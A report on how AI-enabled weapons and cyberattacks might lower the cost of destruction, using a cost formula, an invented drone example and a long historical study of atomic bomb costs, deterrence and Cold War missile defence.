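# How AI-enabled attacks that cut the cost of destruction change deterrence and defence

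## What is the cost of destruction, and why might it matter?

In this report, the cost of destruction is the total amount an attacker spends to inflict a given amount of damage. In December 1945 the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, told a US Senate committee that the bomb destroyed a given area 10 to 100 times more cheaply than conventional bombing, according to a hearing record transcribed by the bookseller Ptak (2019). The cost of destruction affects how much harm a hostile state or group can afford to do and how much its victims must spend in response. It can also give rivals a reason to agree on limits.

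In an AI-enabled attack, artificial intelligence does work that people or costlier equipment would otherwise do, such as steering a drone onto a vehicle or finding a software flaw that lets an intruder in. If AI does that work for less money, the attacker spends less. Oppenheimer's range was a factor of ten to a factor of a hundred. Whether AI cuts costs by anywhere near that much is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between drones, cyberattack, biological weapons and nuclear forces.

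### Adding up the cost

For one type of weapon, the cost of destruction k is:

k = (F/N + m + d) / (p × D)

The top line of the formula is the attacker's spending per weapon. F is the cost of developing the weapon, and N is the number of weapons that share that cost. The unit cost, m, is the cost of making one more weapon. The cost of delivery and operators, d, includes crews, launchers, fuel and the intelligence work that finds the target. The bottom line is the damage the attacker can expect from each weapon, which is the chance that it hits, p, times the damage one hit does, D. If D is measured in dollars, k is the dollars spent per dollar of damage. D could also be measured in square miles flattened or days without electricity, as long as both sides of a comparison use the same unit.

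Headlines about weapons usually report only m. Erik Schuh, a US Air Force analyst, objects to this in *The Hidden Cost of a Missile* (2025). He notes that the navy's SM-2 missile costs about $2.2 million, but that firing one also takes a destroyer, a crew, fuel and a supply line. He would count the costs that belong directly to the weapon and leave out those that every option under comparison shares. He would also ignore money already spent on development, because no later decision can recover it. Schuh is writing about defensive missiles, but the same rules apply to an attacker. Under the last rule, a state that already has a missile can ignore F when it decides whether to fire another, while a group with no weapon yet must pay F before it can fire anything.

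The atomic bomb shows how misleading F/N can be. The wartime project cost two billion dollars and the United States dropped two bombs, which suggests a cost of a billion dollars each. Oppenheimer (1946), in *Atomic Weapons*, thought that figure was too high by something like a factor of a thousand for any country that made bombs in earnest.

An invented example shows how the terms interact. A country spends $100 million developing a one-way attack drone, an uncrewed aircraft that destroys itself on its target, and builds 10,000 of them, so the development cost per drone (F/N) is $10,000. Each drone costs $20,000 to make. Delivery and operators cost another $70,000 per drone, including $50,000 for people. One drone in four hits its target, and each hit does $1 million of damage.

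| Change | Spending per drone | Expected damage per drone | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $250,000 | 0.40 |
| Unit cost m halves | $90,000 | $250,000 | 0.36 |
| Hit rate p doubles | $100,000 | $500,000 | 0.20 |
| One crew runs ten drones | $55,000 | $250,000 | 0.22 |
| All three at once | $45,000 | $500,000 | 0.09 |

Halving the price of the drone lowers k by a tenth, because the drone is a small part of the total cost. With d this large, even a free drone would lower k only to 0.32. Doubling the hit rate halves k, however the spending is divided. Halving the drone's price would do the same only if m were the whole cost.

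In the last row, three large improvements together cut the cost of destruction by a factor of about four and a half. If every drone also hit its target, the factor would be just under nine. A tenfold reduction is hard to reach this way because p cannot rise above 1 and any cost that doesn't fall soon makes up most of the total. Larger gains are possible with a less accurate weapon. If it hits one time in fifty, better guidance could improve its hit rate up to fiftyfold.

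This calculation simplifies p, the chance of a hit, in two ways. The chance depends on the defence as well as the weapon, so a defender who shoots down half of the drones that would otherwise have hit doubles k. It can also change with the size of the attack, since a hundred drones arriving together may overwhelm a defence that would have stopped them one by one.

### Where AI could enter

Most of the spending on a cyberattack goes on the skilled labour needed to find a flaw and write code to exploit it (F), and to choose a victim and move through its network (d). Copying malicious software costs almost nothing, so m is close to zero. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that vulnerable companies far outnumber the people trained to attack them, and that this shortage has held down the number of attacks. They cite earlier research in which turning a vulnerability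 into a working exploit took about three weeks on average. If AI can do this specialist work, F and d both fall. Their argument is a forecast based on the economics of cyberattack rather than a measurement of what attackers now pay.

Better guidance raises p and need not add much to m. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) describes the Ukrainian military as deploying, at scale, models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. These models run on small computers roughly 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200, a high-end data-centre chip. An attacker can therefore put AI aboard a weapon without relying on a data centre. Estimating how much this raises the hit rate requires field data.

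AI could also let one person supervise many weapons instead of flying one, which would cut the wages in d but not the cost of fuel or launchers. Design and manufacture (F and m) might get cheaper too, although software alone does not lower the price of an engine or an explosive charge. The atomic bomb multiplied D, the term that AI seems least likely to change for an ordinary warhead.

### Deterrence, defence and arms control

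Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to attack. In deterrence by punishment, a state threatens to retaliate even if the attack succeeds, for example by keeping bombers ready to destroy the aggressor's cities. In deterrence by denial, a state makes an attack unlikely to succeed or not worth the resources and losses it would involve, for example by burying its command posts and surrounding them with air defences.

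Strategists usually trace the distinction between deterrence and defence to the political scientist Glenn Snyder, who tried to bring the two into a single framework in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). The distinction had mattered less in earlier times. As Kirkus Reviews summarised the book's starting point, the same weapons discouraged an attack and would repel it, until long-range bombers and then nuclear weapons changed that.

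A fall in k weakens denial, because an attacker who can buy ten weapons for the old price of one can lose nine and still get one through. Punishment may not weaken at all, since retaliation can become cheaper by the same factor. *Implications for Military Policy* (Brodie, 1946) took cheap atomic destruction as a reason to put guaranteed retaliation first in American security policy. But punishment depends on attribution (establishing who carried out an attack) and on the attacker's belief that retaliation will follow. That belief was hard to sustain even between well-known opponents. *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War* (Yamashita) counts the credibility of American punishment among NATO's main strategic problems.

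The formula for k includes only the attacker's costs. Scholars use the offence-defence balance to compare them with the defender's. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If the defender has spent $10 billion and the attacker would need $30 billion to break through, the balance is 3, which favours the defence. Critics had complained that the concept had no agreed definition and could not be measured; Glaser and Kaufmann replied that these critics exaggerated the difficulty. Shutting down a hospital's computers takes no territory, so a broader definition works better across drones, software and disease: how much an attacker must spend to succeed, compared with what a defender must spend to prevent it.

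Defence planners often use a narrower figure, the cost-exchange ratio, which is what the defender spends to stop one more weapon divided by what the attacker spends to add it. Suppose stopping one of the invented drones costs $900,000. Adding a drone costs the attacker $90,000 (m plus d, with development already paid for), so the ratio is 10. Counting only the drone's $20,000 price would give a ratio of 45.

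The ratio became a test of policy in 1985. President Reagan had begun the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on shooting down nuclear missiles, and his adviser Paul Nitze said that any such defence must be "cost effective at the margin". *A Curious Criterion* (Costlow, 2022) traces the phrase to a speech that February. Nitze reasoned that if one more interceptor costs less than one more missile, the opponent gains nothing by building missiles to overwhelm the defence, but if it costs more, the defence encourages the opponent to build them. A State Department record shows that a presidential directive adopted the test, and officials began to argue about it almost immediately. Fred Iklé, a senior Pentagon official, told the Los Angeles Times, in *Standards for 'Star Wars' Modified* (1985), that a defence should not be rejected solely because it cost even twice as much as the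 offence.

Costlow agrees with Iklé and goes further. He argues that the value of the thing defended is what counts, since a weapon able to sink a $13 billion aircraft carrier surely costs far less than the carrier, yet the United States builds carriers anyway. Wes Rumbaugh makes a similar case in *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. According to press reports, the US Navy fired $2 million missiles at $2,000 drones that the Houthi movement launched from Yemen. By those figures, each missile cost 1,000 times as much as a drone, but the missiles were protecting a ship worth about $2 billion and the sailors aboard.

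The objection is sound for a single engagement, or for a rare catastrophe such as an attack with a handful of nuclear warheads. It is weaker when the attacker can strike every week. Rumbaugh concedes that the United States cannot keep intercepting every Houthi missile indefinitely, and that air defence only gives it time to find another way to end the threat. A bad cost ratio is therefore a sign that the defender may not be able to keep up its defence. How long it can do so depends on how much richer it is than the attacker and how many weapons the attacker can make.

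Arms control means agreed limits between rivals on the weapons they build, keep or use. It normally needs verification, which means checking that the parties keep the agreement. Costs matter because each side's restraint depends on what it expects the other to build. Nitze's plan, reproduced in the State Department's *Editorial Note* on his speech, paired deep cuts in offensive nuclear arms with a growing role for defences. The Soviet government answered that American defences would force it to build more missiles, a believable threat because missiles were cheaper than interceptors.

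### Three meanings of "cheaper"

People who say that AI makes attack cheaper may mean any of three things, and the consequences differ.

Cheaper attacks may mean that the same attacker can do more damage with the same budget. This is a fall in k for somebody who could already attack. Between two states that know each other well, it would make a war more destructive if deterrence failed. It would not necessarily make war more likely, because each side can still identify the other and can retaliate more cheaply than before.

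Lower costs may mean that more attackers can afford to attack, and k is a poor guide to this. If AI cut the invented drone's development cost from $100 million to $1 million, k would fall from 0.40 to 0.36 for a country that builds 10,000 drones, a change it would hardly notice. For a group that wants only 100 drones, k would fall from 4.36 to 0.40, and the money it needs before building its first drone would fall a hundredfold. Retaliation gets harder when there are more possible culprits, some of them with no territory or cities to threaten, and treaties between governments do not bind groups that never signed them.

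More targets also become worth attacking. Many firms spend little on computer security because attackers have had better uses for their time, and Murphy and Stone expect AI to end that protection by lowering the cost of each additional attack. Denial would then have to work in thousands of places that have not needed it before.

Or they may mean that attack has become cheaper relative to defence. This is a claim about the offence-defence balance, and it can be false even if k falls steeply. If AI cuts the cost of finding software flaws tenfold for everyone, the defender can also find and repair them more cheaply. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, built simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks in which growing investment in a conflict favours the attacker when investment is low and the defender once it is high.

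A program contains a limited number of flaws, and a cyberattacker needs one that the defender has not yet fixed. When both sides search a little, they tend to find different flaws, and the attacker gets in. When both search hard enough, the defender finds nearly all of them and little remains to exploit. Cheaper searching has much the same effect as a bigger budget, so a large enough fall in its cost could help the defence. However, real software keeps changing, and each update can bring new flaws. The result also assumes that the defender makes the effort to search. Murphy and Stone criticise this whole literature for making that assumption, because they say most companies do not make the effort.

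## Did the atomic bomb make destruction cheaper?

Oppenheimer gave his estimate at hearings of the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945). He had called atomic weapons cheap instruments of devastation, and Senator Thomas Hart of Connecticut asked him to explain. In Ptak's transcript, Oppenheimer began with the price of ordinary bombing. He had seen a figure of $10 per pound of explosive delivered to the enemy, which he believed Army Ordnance used for the overall cost of delivery. He could not vouch for the figure but thought it "surely not a crazy one".

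He then took 10,000 tons of TNT as a round number for the power of one atomic bomb. A ton here is 2,000 pounds, so delivering the same explosive in ordinary bombs would cost:

10,000 tons × 2,000 pounds × $10 = $200 million

He told Hart that an atomic bomb and the equipment to deliver it would cost far less than that. He gave no price for the bomb, partly because he did not know it and partly because secrecy would have stopped him from revealing it.

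Hart questioned the comparison because ordinary bombs spread their explosive over a wide area, while an atomic bomb releases it all at one point and wastes much of it on ground it has already flattened. Oppenheimer replied that he had partly allowed for this by counting the atomic bomb as 10,000 tons of explosive, which was less than it really released. He said the atomic bomb was more than 100 times cheaper for the same tonnage and 10 to 100 times cheaper for the same area destroyed, though he did not know where in that range the answer lay. He added that nobody would use an atomic bomb to knock out three houses, so the saving depends on having a large target.

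A few weeks earlier, Oppenheimer had said that a billion dollars per bomb was about a thousand times too high, which implies a price of about $1 million. That figure assumed production in quantity, which the United States had barely begun.

### Shockley, Arnold and Brodie

The physicist William Shockley made a similar calculation in late 1945, in a five-page paper for a group under Vannevar Bush that was working out American policy on atomic weapons. *William Shockley on the Economics of the “Atomic Bomb Art”* (Ptak, 2008) reports that he put the cost of conventional bombing at about $6.5 million per square mile destroyed and that of atomic bombing at about $600,000.

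The atomic bomb was about 11 times cheaper by those figures. Ptak describes Shockley's conclusion as a hundredfold saving, but the sentence he quotes from the paper gives a range of 10 to 100. Shockley also expected the cost per square mile to fall by another factor of ten as the technology matured, which would bring the saving to about 110-fold. He thought the lower cost would let small nations do great damage, and that one person might eventually be able to destroy the world.

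General Henry Arnold, who had commanded the Army Air Forces, wrote a chapter for *One World or None* (Compton, Arnold and colleagues, 1946), a book that explained the atomic bomb to the public. According to Time's review of the book, *World War III Preview*, Arnold believed that atomic bombs could have done in a single day everything that B-29s did to Japan in the whole campaign. He put the cost at $200 million, or 200 atomic bombs at $1 million each. Oppenheimer also gave a figure of $200 million, but his was the cost of the conventional bombing that one atomic bomb would replace.

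Arnold had recently taken a different view in a November 1945 report to the Secretary of War, where he wrote of "the great unit cost of the atomic bomb" and concluded that nearly every bomb would have to reach its target. The strategist Bernard Brodie quoted that passage to dispute it. Like Oppenheimer, he blamed the high cost per bomb on the small number built so far. More than three-quarters of the $2 billion had gone into plants and facilities, which would go on producing.

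Brodie expected the cost of a bomb to fall to about $1 million, less than the price of two B-17 bombers. He called a bomb at that price "a very cheap missile indeed" if it did a billion dollars of damage, which he considered a conservative figure. In the formula for k, that is a tenth of a cent per dollar of damage. If nine bombs in ten missed, the cost would still be only a cent per dollar. Brodie took the $1 million figure from Oppenheimer, so it does not independently confirm Oppenheimer's estimate.

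### The price of explosive energy

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* suggests that early atomic bombs may not have provided more energy per dollar than conventional explosives. Their gain was in energy per kilogram, which jumped by the equivalent of about seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. In 2014 dollars, a ton of TNT cost about $10,500. The same energy from an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 counting only the cost of making one more bomb, and about $111,000 counting each bomb's share of the wartime project as well.

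The figure of $111,000 comes from dividing a project cost of about $20 billion in 2014 dollars by the combined yield of nine bombs of 20,000 tons each. The United States had reportedly built nine bombs by the end of its 1946 tests at Bikini Atoll. AI Impacts took that count from a question-and-answer website that cited a specialist history.

The figure of $16,800 rests on an anecdote. Just before the plane carrying the Nagasaki bomb took off, Admiral Purnell asked the pilot, Charles Sweeney, whether he knew what the bomb had cost, and Sweeney said about $25 million. Nobody knows where Sweeney got the number or whether it included any of the cost of the plants. If the bomb actually cost $10 million, it would have been cheaper than TNT even by this measure.

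The price of TNT is also weak evidence. AI Impacts dates it to 1920, 25 years before the bomb, but its footnote cites hearings on a spending bill for 1918. The price covers only the explosive filling, not the bomb's casing, fuse or assembly, and the study acknowledges that it may greatly understate the cost of conventional bombs. An earlier post from the same project, *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* (Grace, 2015), put the yield of an early bomb at 200,000 tons, ten times the later figure of 20,000. The later figure is the one that fits Oppenheimer's remark that the real bomb released more than 10,000 tons.

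The study's data are too poor to establish that atomic explosive cost more than TNT, but its results make it hard to argue that the first bombs were a cheap source of explosive energy.

### Explosive at the factory and explosive on the target

Most of the disagreement disappears once both sides use dollars of the same year. AI Impacts multiplied Sweeney's $25 million by about 13 to convert it to 2014 dollars. Dividing the price of TNT by the same factor gives about 39 cents a pound in 1945. Oppenheimer put the price of a pound of explosive delivered to the enemy at $10, roughly 26 times as much. If both prices are right, about 96% of what the United States spent on bombing went on something other than the explosive.

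Philip Morrison, a physicist who had helped to assemble the bombs on the Pacific island of Tinian, told the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy what that money bought. He described six runways, each nearly two miles long, and several hundred B-29s that cost a million dollars apiece. Tens of thousands of specialists flew and repaired the planes, and tankers brought in thousands of tons of aviation fuel. The bombers in a big raid needed an hour and a half to take off, one every 15 seconds.

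The atomic mission needed about 25 people from Los Alamos, a few huts fitted out as laboratories and one plane to carry the bomb. Morrison could imagine the United States launching a thousand atomic bombs from an airfield like Tinian's, but he said it could never build a thousand such airfields for ordinary bombs because there were not enough people.

The atomic bomb therefore saved money mainly on delivery (d in the formula), because a single aircraft could carry so much destructive power. Comparing the cost of explosives at the factory leaves out that saving. Grace noted at the time that a nuclear weapon needs one plane while bombing with many small bombs needs many, and that the planes and crews appeared to cost much more than the bombs.

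### How large was the saving?

Whether the atomic bomb made destruction cheaper depends on the price of a bomb and how much ordinary bombing it replaced, and both are uncertain. There are three figures for the price, in 1945 dollars: Oppenheimer's $1 million, Sweeney's $25 million, and $222 million, which is the project's $2 billion cost divided by nine bombs.

Estimates of how much conventional bombing one atomic bomb replaced vary by a factor of at least four. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, told the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy that it might take as many as 2,000 planes to match one bomb's physical damage. Morrison compared the bomb to a raid by a thousand planes. Brodie thought that destroying Hiroshima would have taken at least 500 bomber flights. He reported that some Air Force officers, keen to play down the new weapon, equated the damage with two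 days of routine bombing.

If each plane carried five tons, Groves's 2,000 planes would deliver the 10,000 tons that Oppenheimer assumed, for $200 million, and Brodie's 500 would deliver 2,500 tons for $50 million. Oppenheimer said that the Nagasaki bomb would have destroyed ten square miles if the city had been that large. At Shockley's figure of $6.5 million per square mile, destroying that area with ordinary bombers would have cost $65 million, which is near the lower of the two estimates.

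The radius that a blast destroys grows with the cube root of its energy, so the area grows with the energy raised to the power of two-thirds. A 20,000-ton atomic bomb therefore flattens about 740 times the area that a one-ton bomb does (20,000^(2/3) ≈ 740). Matching it would take at least 740 one-ton bombs, dropped with no misses and no overlap. At $10 a pound, they would cost about $15 million. No air force in 1945 could bomb that precisely, so the real cost was certainly higher.

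The table divides each of these conventional costs by each price for the atomic bomb. A result above 1 means the atomic bomb was cheaper.

| Conventional alternative | Its cost | Bomb at $1 million | Bomb at $25 million | Bomb at $222 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tons delivered at $10 a pound | $200 million | 200 | 8 | 0.9 |
| Ten square miles destroyed at $6.5 million each | $65 million | 65 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
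| 740 one-ton bombs in a perfect pattern | $15 million | 15 | 0.6 | 0.07 |
| 20,000 tons of TNT at the factory | $16 million | 16 | 0.6 | 0.07 |

Both of Oppenheimer's ratios are consistent with a bomb that costs $1 million. At that cost, the saving by tonnage is 200-fold, which fits his "more than 100", and the savings by area are 15-fold and 65-fold, which fit his range of 10 to 100. The saving is at most eightfold if the bomb costs $25 million, and there is no saving if it costs $222 million.

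The relevant price depends on whether a government already has the plants. A government deciding whether to start a bomb project to make nine bombs would have to pay about $222 million for each. One that already has the plants need only consider the cost of the next bomb, which in August 1945 may have been around $25 million, if Sweeney was right. Oppenheimer's $1 million price leaves out the cost of the plants and assumes that they are already running at scale, so it was a forecast when he gave it.

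All three prices for the atomic bomb leave out the cost of delivering it, while the first three conventional figures include delivery. Adding that cost changes the comparison considerably if the bomb costs $1 million, though hardly at all if it costs $25 million. If the attacker lost a million-dollar B-29 on every mission, an attack with a $1 million bomb would cost $2 million, and the 200-fold saving would fall to 100-fold.

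A defended target could cost far more to reach. Japan's air defences were weak by August 1945, and Arnold reported that November that a heavy bomber was certain of success only when its side controlled the air. He expected to still need a large air operation to deliver one or two bombs. At $10 per pound carried, a bomber with a five-ton load costs $100,000 per flight. If 100 supporting aircraft each cost as much, the attack would cost about $11 million, and the saving would be 18-fold by Oppenheimer's figure for conventional bombing and about sixfold by Shockley's. None of these sums includes the cost of capturing Tinian.

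Oppenheimer's range therefore looks reasonable for a country that makes bombs in large numbers and can deliver them without a large escort. It does not describe what the United States had achieved by the end of the war.

### Cheaper bombs and a bigger bill

Time's *Terribly More Terrible* quotes Oppenheimer's prediction that atomic weapons "ten or 20 years from now will be very cheap". The best available check on this is from 2013, when the United States was planning about 3,000 nuclear weapons for $60 billion, or $20 million each. Assuming a yield of 50,000 tons per weapon, AI Impacts estimated a cost of $400 per ton of TNT equivalent, about one-fortieth of the cost for an early bomb and well below the price of TNT.

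In 1945 money, $20 million is about $1.5 million, very close to Oppenheimer's forecast. The match may be partly luck, because some of the 3,000 weapons were apparently refurbished, which should cost less than building new ones, and 50,000 tons is the maximum yield of only one of the designs. The cost per ton also fell more than the cost of destroying a given area. By the two-thirds rule, a 50,000-ton bomb releases two and a half times the energy of a 20,000-ton bomb but flattens less than twice the area.

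The falling price of destruction did not save the United States money. *Atomic Audit*, a Brookings Institution study edited by Stephen Schwartz, put American nuclear spending at more than $5 trillion over more than fifty years, in a passage quoted by AI Impacts. That is about 250 times the cost of the wartime project, although the two figures use dollars of different years. By 1950, according to the same passage, officials considered nuclear weapons relatively inexpensive ("a bigger bang for a buck") and had built them into American forces on that basis.

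Oppenheimer could still be right despite the $5 trillion bill, because he was comparing the costs of destroying a square mile, and the United States destroyed no cities with these weapons after 1945. It spent the money hoping to prevent a third world war, and the formula for k has no term for that. Some observers credit the weapons with keeping the peace and therefore call them cost-effective. *Atomic Audit* is more sceptical, saying that nobody ever validated the assumption that the weapons were cheap, and that the cost of the whole effort received little attention for half a century.

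## How did cheap nuclear destruction change deterrence and defence?

Brodie argued in two chapters of *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946) that plentiful atomic bombs would defeat any air defence that was less than nearly perfect, and that a country's security would therefore depend on its ability to retaliate.

### Nine bombs wasted for each one that arrives

A wartime air force had to send the same bombers out repeatedly because each carried only a few tons of bombs. It could keep this up only if about 90% of them returned from each raid, though Brodie warned against taking this rule of thumb too literally. Defenders could therefore wear the attacker down even if nine in ten bombers got through. An air force that lost a tenth of its planes on every raid and could not replace them would have about a third left after ten raids.

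An atomic bomber needs to reach its target only once. Brodie imagined a country with 5,000 atomic bombs, 500 of which would be enough to practically eliminate its enemy's industry. It could lose nine bombs for each one that arrived. If an attacker has B bombs and needs n of them to arrive, the defence must stop more than a fraction 1 − n/B, which here is 90%.

At $1 million each, the 5,000 bombs would cost $5 billion. Brodie estimated that the United States had spent enough on the war to buy 200,000 or 300,000. No country had close to 5,000 in 1946, but he thought a great power could build that many in ten or fifteen years. He expected the number of bombs a country would risk to depend more on how many it had than on the price of each. Similarly, the US Navy was reluctant to risk its few battleships after Pearl Harbor because it could not replace them, but once it had more, it sent them into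 dangerous waters off Normandy and Okinawa.

The argument depends both on bombs being plentiful and on a city being unable to absorb even a few hits. London's defence against the V-1, a German flying bomb, was among the most successful of the war. On its best day, 28 August 1944, the defenders shot down 97 of 101 V-1s, and four reached London. Brodie observed that if those four had been atomic bombs, the survivors would not have considered the record good. With conventional warheads, about 2,300 V-1s hit the city in eighty days, and its vital services kept running.

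General Arnold had argued that atomic bombers needed control of the air to be certain of success. Brodie answered by imagining 3,000 bombers, each carrying an atomic bomb and flying separately towards the 92 American cities with at least 100,000 people. He thought it all too likely that few of the cities would escape, even if 9,000 fighters met the bombers. If the fighters shot down 90% of the bombers, 300 would remain, about three per city. He also pointed to the fighting off Okinawa, where Japan lost more than 4,000 planes in two months but sank or damaged 253 American warships.

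The bomb also made other weapons worth using. Brodie doubted that Germany's V-2 rockets, which carried about a ton of explosive, had done as much economic damage as they cost, but even a far more expensive rocket would be a bargain with an atomic warhead. An attacker could also justify sacrificing a bomber on a one-way flight, which greatly extended its range. He estimated that a plane able to fly 6,000 miles nonstop had an effective range of less than 1,500 miles on ordinary bombing missions, because it needed fuel for the return trip and room for a worthwhile load.

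Louis Ridenour, a physicist and radar expert, reached a similar conclusion in "There Is No Defense", his chapter of *One World or None*. According to Time, he argued that even the most elaborate precautions would let a good proportion of the bombs through, and that a few would be enough. The Federation of American Scientists' *Revisiting One World or None* (2007) credits him with predicting cruise missiles and the difficulty of building a missile defence.

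Later estimates of the share of bombers a defence could stop were far below 90%. Millard Caldwell, the head of federal civil defence, reported in *U.S. Must Build Civil Defense* that General Hoyt Vandenberg, the US Air Force chief of staff, thought the United States could shoot down 30% at best. The Soviet Union did no better, although it outspent the United States on air defence for more than a decade. The Secretary of Defense's draft memorandum to President Johnson, *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (1966), reported that American officials generally agreed about 85% of US bombers would reach their targets, and described most of the Soviet spending as wasted.

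### Retaliation comes first

Oppenheimer had called the atomic bomb a weapon for aggressors, with surprise and terror built into it. Brodie replied that this was true only if the aggressor did not have to fear retaliation, since destroying an enemy's cities a few hours before losing one's own would be no victory. Retaliation did not have to be certain to deter an attack. "The prediction is more important than the fact," he wrote, so a good chance of retaliation, or the belief that there was one, would be enough.

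Brodie concluded that the purpose of armed forces must change from winning wars to averting them. Guaranteed retaliation required weapons, crews and commanders that would survive an attack. He worried that the president, his successors and the senior military leaders all worked in Washington, where one bomb might throw the whole response into confusion.

If deterrence depends on retaliation, a lead in the number of bombs soon loses its value. Brodie argued that if 2,000 bombs could destroy either country's economy, it would matter little that one side had 6,000 and the other 2,000. Oppenheimer (1953) made a similar argument about the arms race with the Soviet Union in *Atomic Weapons and American Policy*, writing that America's twenty-thousandth bomb would not in any deep strategic sense offset the Soviet Union's two-thousandth. He compared the two countries to scorpions in a bottle, each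 able to kill the other only by risking its own life.

Oppenheimer still thought defence was worthwhile. In this report's terms, he wanted some denial alongside punishment. He was dismayed to hear a senior officer of the Air Defense Command say that American policy was to protect the bomber force but not really the country, because protecting the country would interfere with retaliation. Oppenheimer called this folly. He expected better air defences to delay the threat and give the Soviet Union another reason not to attack, even though they could not solve the problem permanently.

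### The New Look

President Eisenhower, who took office in 1953, was the first to build a national strategy around the low cost of nuclear weapons. His New Look policy, popularly summarized as "more bang for the buck", relied on the threat of nuclear retaliation to deter the Soviet Union and its allies, which allowed him to hold down spending on soldiers and conventional arms.

Reliance on nuclear weapons was already plain in July 1953, when Oppenheimer wrote that they were almost the only means anyone had in mind to keep a great battle in Europe from becoming a long war like Korea's, but larger. He objected that the plans were too rigid, because they committed the United States to a massive attack at the start of a war.

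Brodie saw the bomb's cheapness as a reason to fear it, since it put the destruction of a country within easy reach. Supporters of the New Look saw it as a reason to depend on the bomb, because retaliation cost less than an army large enough to hold Europe. The two positions are compatible, but the second concerns budgets and compares the cost of atomic bombs with that of soldiers rather than other bombs.

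### The argument over missile defence

Long-range missiles gave the United States a new reason to ask whether it could afford a defence. In 1959 the Army proposed Nike-Zeus, a system of interceptors around 35 areas of the country. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, written in late 1966, describes a plan for 120 batteries, typically with 50 interceptors each. The total cost was $13 billion to $14 billion, or about $2.2 million to $2.3 million per interceptor, including its share of the radars. The Army intended to fire three interceptors at each incoming missile, so trying to stop one missile would cost $6.5 million to $7 million.

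Those figures assume that the defender knows where the missile is going. As McNamara pointed out, each battery could protect only its own area, so the defender had to divide its interceptors in advance while the attacker could concentrate on any target it chose. To be ready for one more missile at any of the 35 areas, the Army would have needed three more interceptors at each. At the average price, those 105 interceptors would have cost roughly $230 million to $245 million, while the attacker would have paid for only one missile. Existing radars might have handled some of the extra interceptors, which would have lowered the defender's cost.

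President Eisenhower rejected the plan because the technology was unproven. By 1966 its successor, Nike-X, had faster radars and two kinds of interceptor, one with a range of more than 400 nautical miles. About a dozen batteries of these could cover the whole country to some degree, so the attacker gained less from concentrating its missiles.

McNamara still opposed a heavy defence of American cities because he expected the Soviet Union to respond by building more missiles. He reasoned that Soviet leaders, like American leaders, needed to be able to destroy the other country after absorbing a first strike. If an American defence threatened that ability, the Soviet Union would restore it, and Americans would be no safer.

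His evidence that offence could win such a race cheaply came mainly from the American side. He estimated that a full Soviet missile defence would cost $20 billion to $25 billion. The United States had spent about $1.2 billion over five or six years developing penetration aids, which help missiles get past defences. By those figures, the defender would spend 17 to 21 times as much as the attacker.

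This estimate of the cost-exchange ratio is weak because it compares the price of a complete defence with the development costs of only part of the response. The United States was also improving its missiles, partly as a hedge against a Soviet defence. *Recommended FY67 71 SRF*, a Pentagon plan for its strategic forces, put the cost of replacing older Minuteman missiles at $2.9 billion over five years and the cost of developing the submarine-launched Poseidon at $1.1 billion. Adding both to the $1.2 billion lowers the ratio to about 4 or 5. Including the cost of building the Poseidons would lower it further, but counting only part of the new missiles' cost as a response to the Soviet defence would raise it.

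The available figures for single weapons also favour the attacker. McNamara estimated that each Soviet Galosh interceptor around Moscow cost at least $15 million, including its launcher and its share of the radars. Two reloads per launcher would lower the cost per interceptor to about $6 million, but he doubted that crews could reload fast enough for a second shot to matter. The Pentagon planned to spend about $115 million on research into penetration aids in 1967, less than the cost of eight Galosh interceptors without reloads.

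A smaller system was easier to justify. An earlier draft of McNamara's memorandum, dated 2 December 1966, opposed deployment for any purpose. The later draft still rejected a heavy defence against the Soviet Union but said a light one, costing about $4 billion plus $200 million a year, might be worth having. It could keep American deaths from an attack by 75 Chinese missiles below two million, and perhaps prevent them altogether if China had no more than 25. The light system might have been a good purchase because China could not quickly build enough missiles to overwhelm it, even though $4 billion spread over 75 missiles is about $53 million each, which is surely a poor exchange.

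McNamara announced a light missile defence system in September 1967. *U.S. to Build Missile Defense but Still Wants Arms Controls* described it as a $5 billion defence against China. The speech puzzled people because most of it was about the futility of the arms race. Morton Halperin, in *The Decision to Deploy the ABM*, looked for an explanation in bureaucratic and domestic politics.

McNamara (1967), in *Mutual Deterrence*, gave the clearest official version of Brodie's calculation. He said that American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and that 400 of them would kill over a third of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. A Soviet defence would therefore have to stop about 82% of the weapons on alert to keep the damage below that level.

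McNamara also said that money was not the issue, according to the US Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967). He meant that the United States could afford a heavy defence, but the Soviet Union would add enough missiles to "cancel out our defensive advantage". His prediction still depended on cost, because the Soviet Union had to be able to afford the extra missiles. Senator Mike Mansfield estimated that a race in missile defences would cost each country $40 billion, as Time reported in *The Missing Card*.

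In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union accepted that they would remain vulnerable to each other by signing the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each country two defended sites with up to 100 interceptors at each. Even if all 200 permitted Soviet interceptors had hit, they would have stopped fewer than a tenth of the 2,200 American weapons that McNamara had counted in 1967.

In 1985 Nitze turned McNamara's argument into a rule that a defence must be "cost effective at the margin". The test compares the price of the next interceptor with the price of the next missile. The 1966 figures cannot settle whether a defence would have passed, because they give only the costs of whole programmes or the average cost per interceptor. They do suggest that a heavy defence would have failed, since the attacker keeps a several-fold cost advantage even with a generous allowance for the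 attacker's own costs.

### Would it have happened without the low price?

The political scientist Robert Jervis attributed the changes in superpower politics to mutual vulnerability. Each side could destroy the other even if it was losing the fighting, so neither could protect itself by winning. On this view, the important questions were how much the weapons could destroy, how quickly, and whether enough of them would survive an attack.

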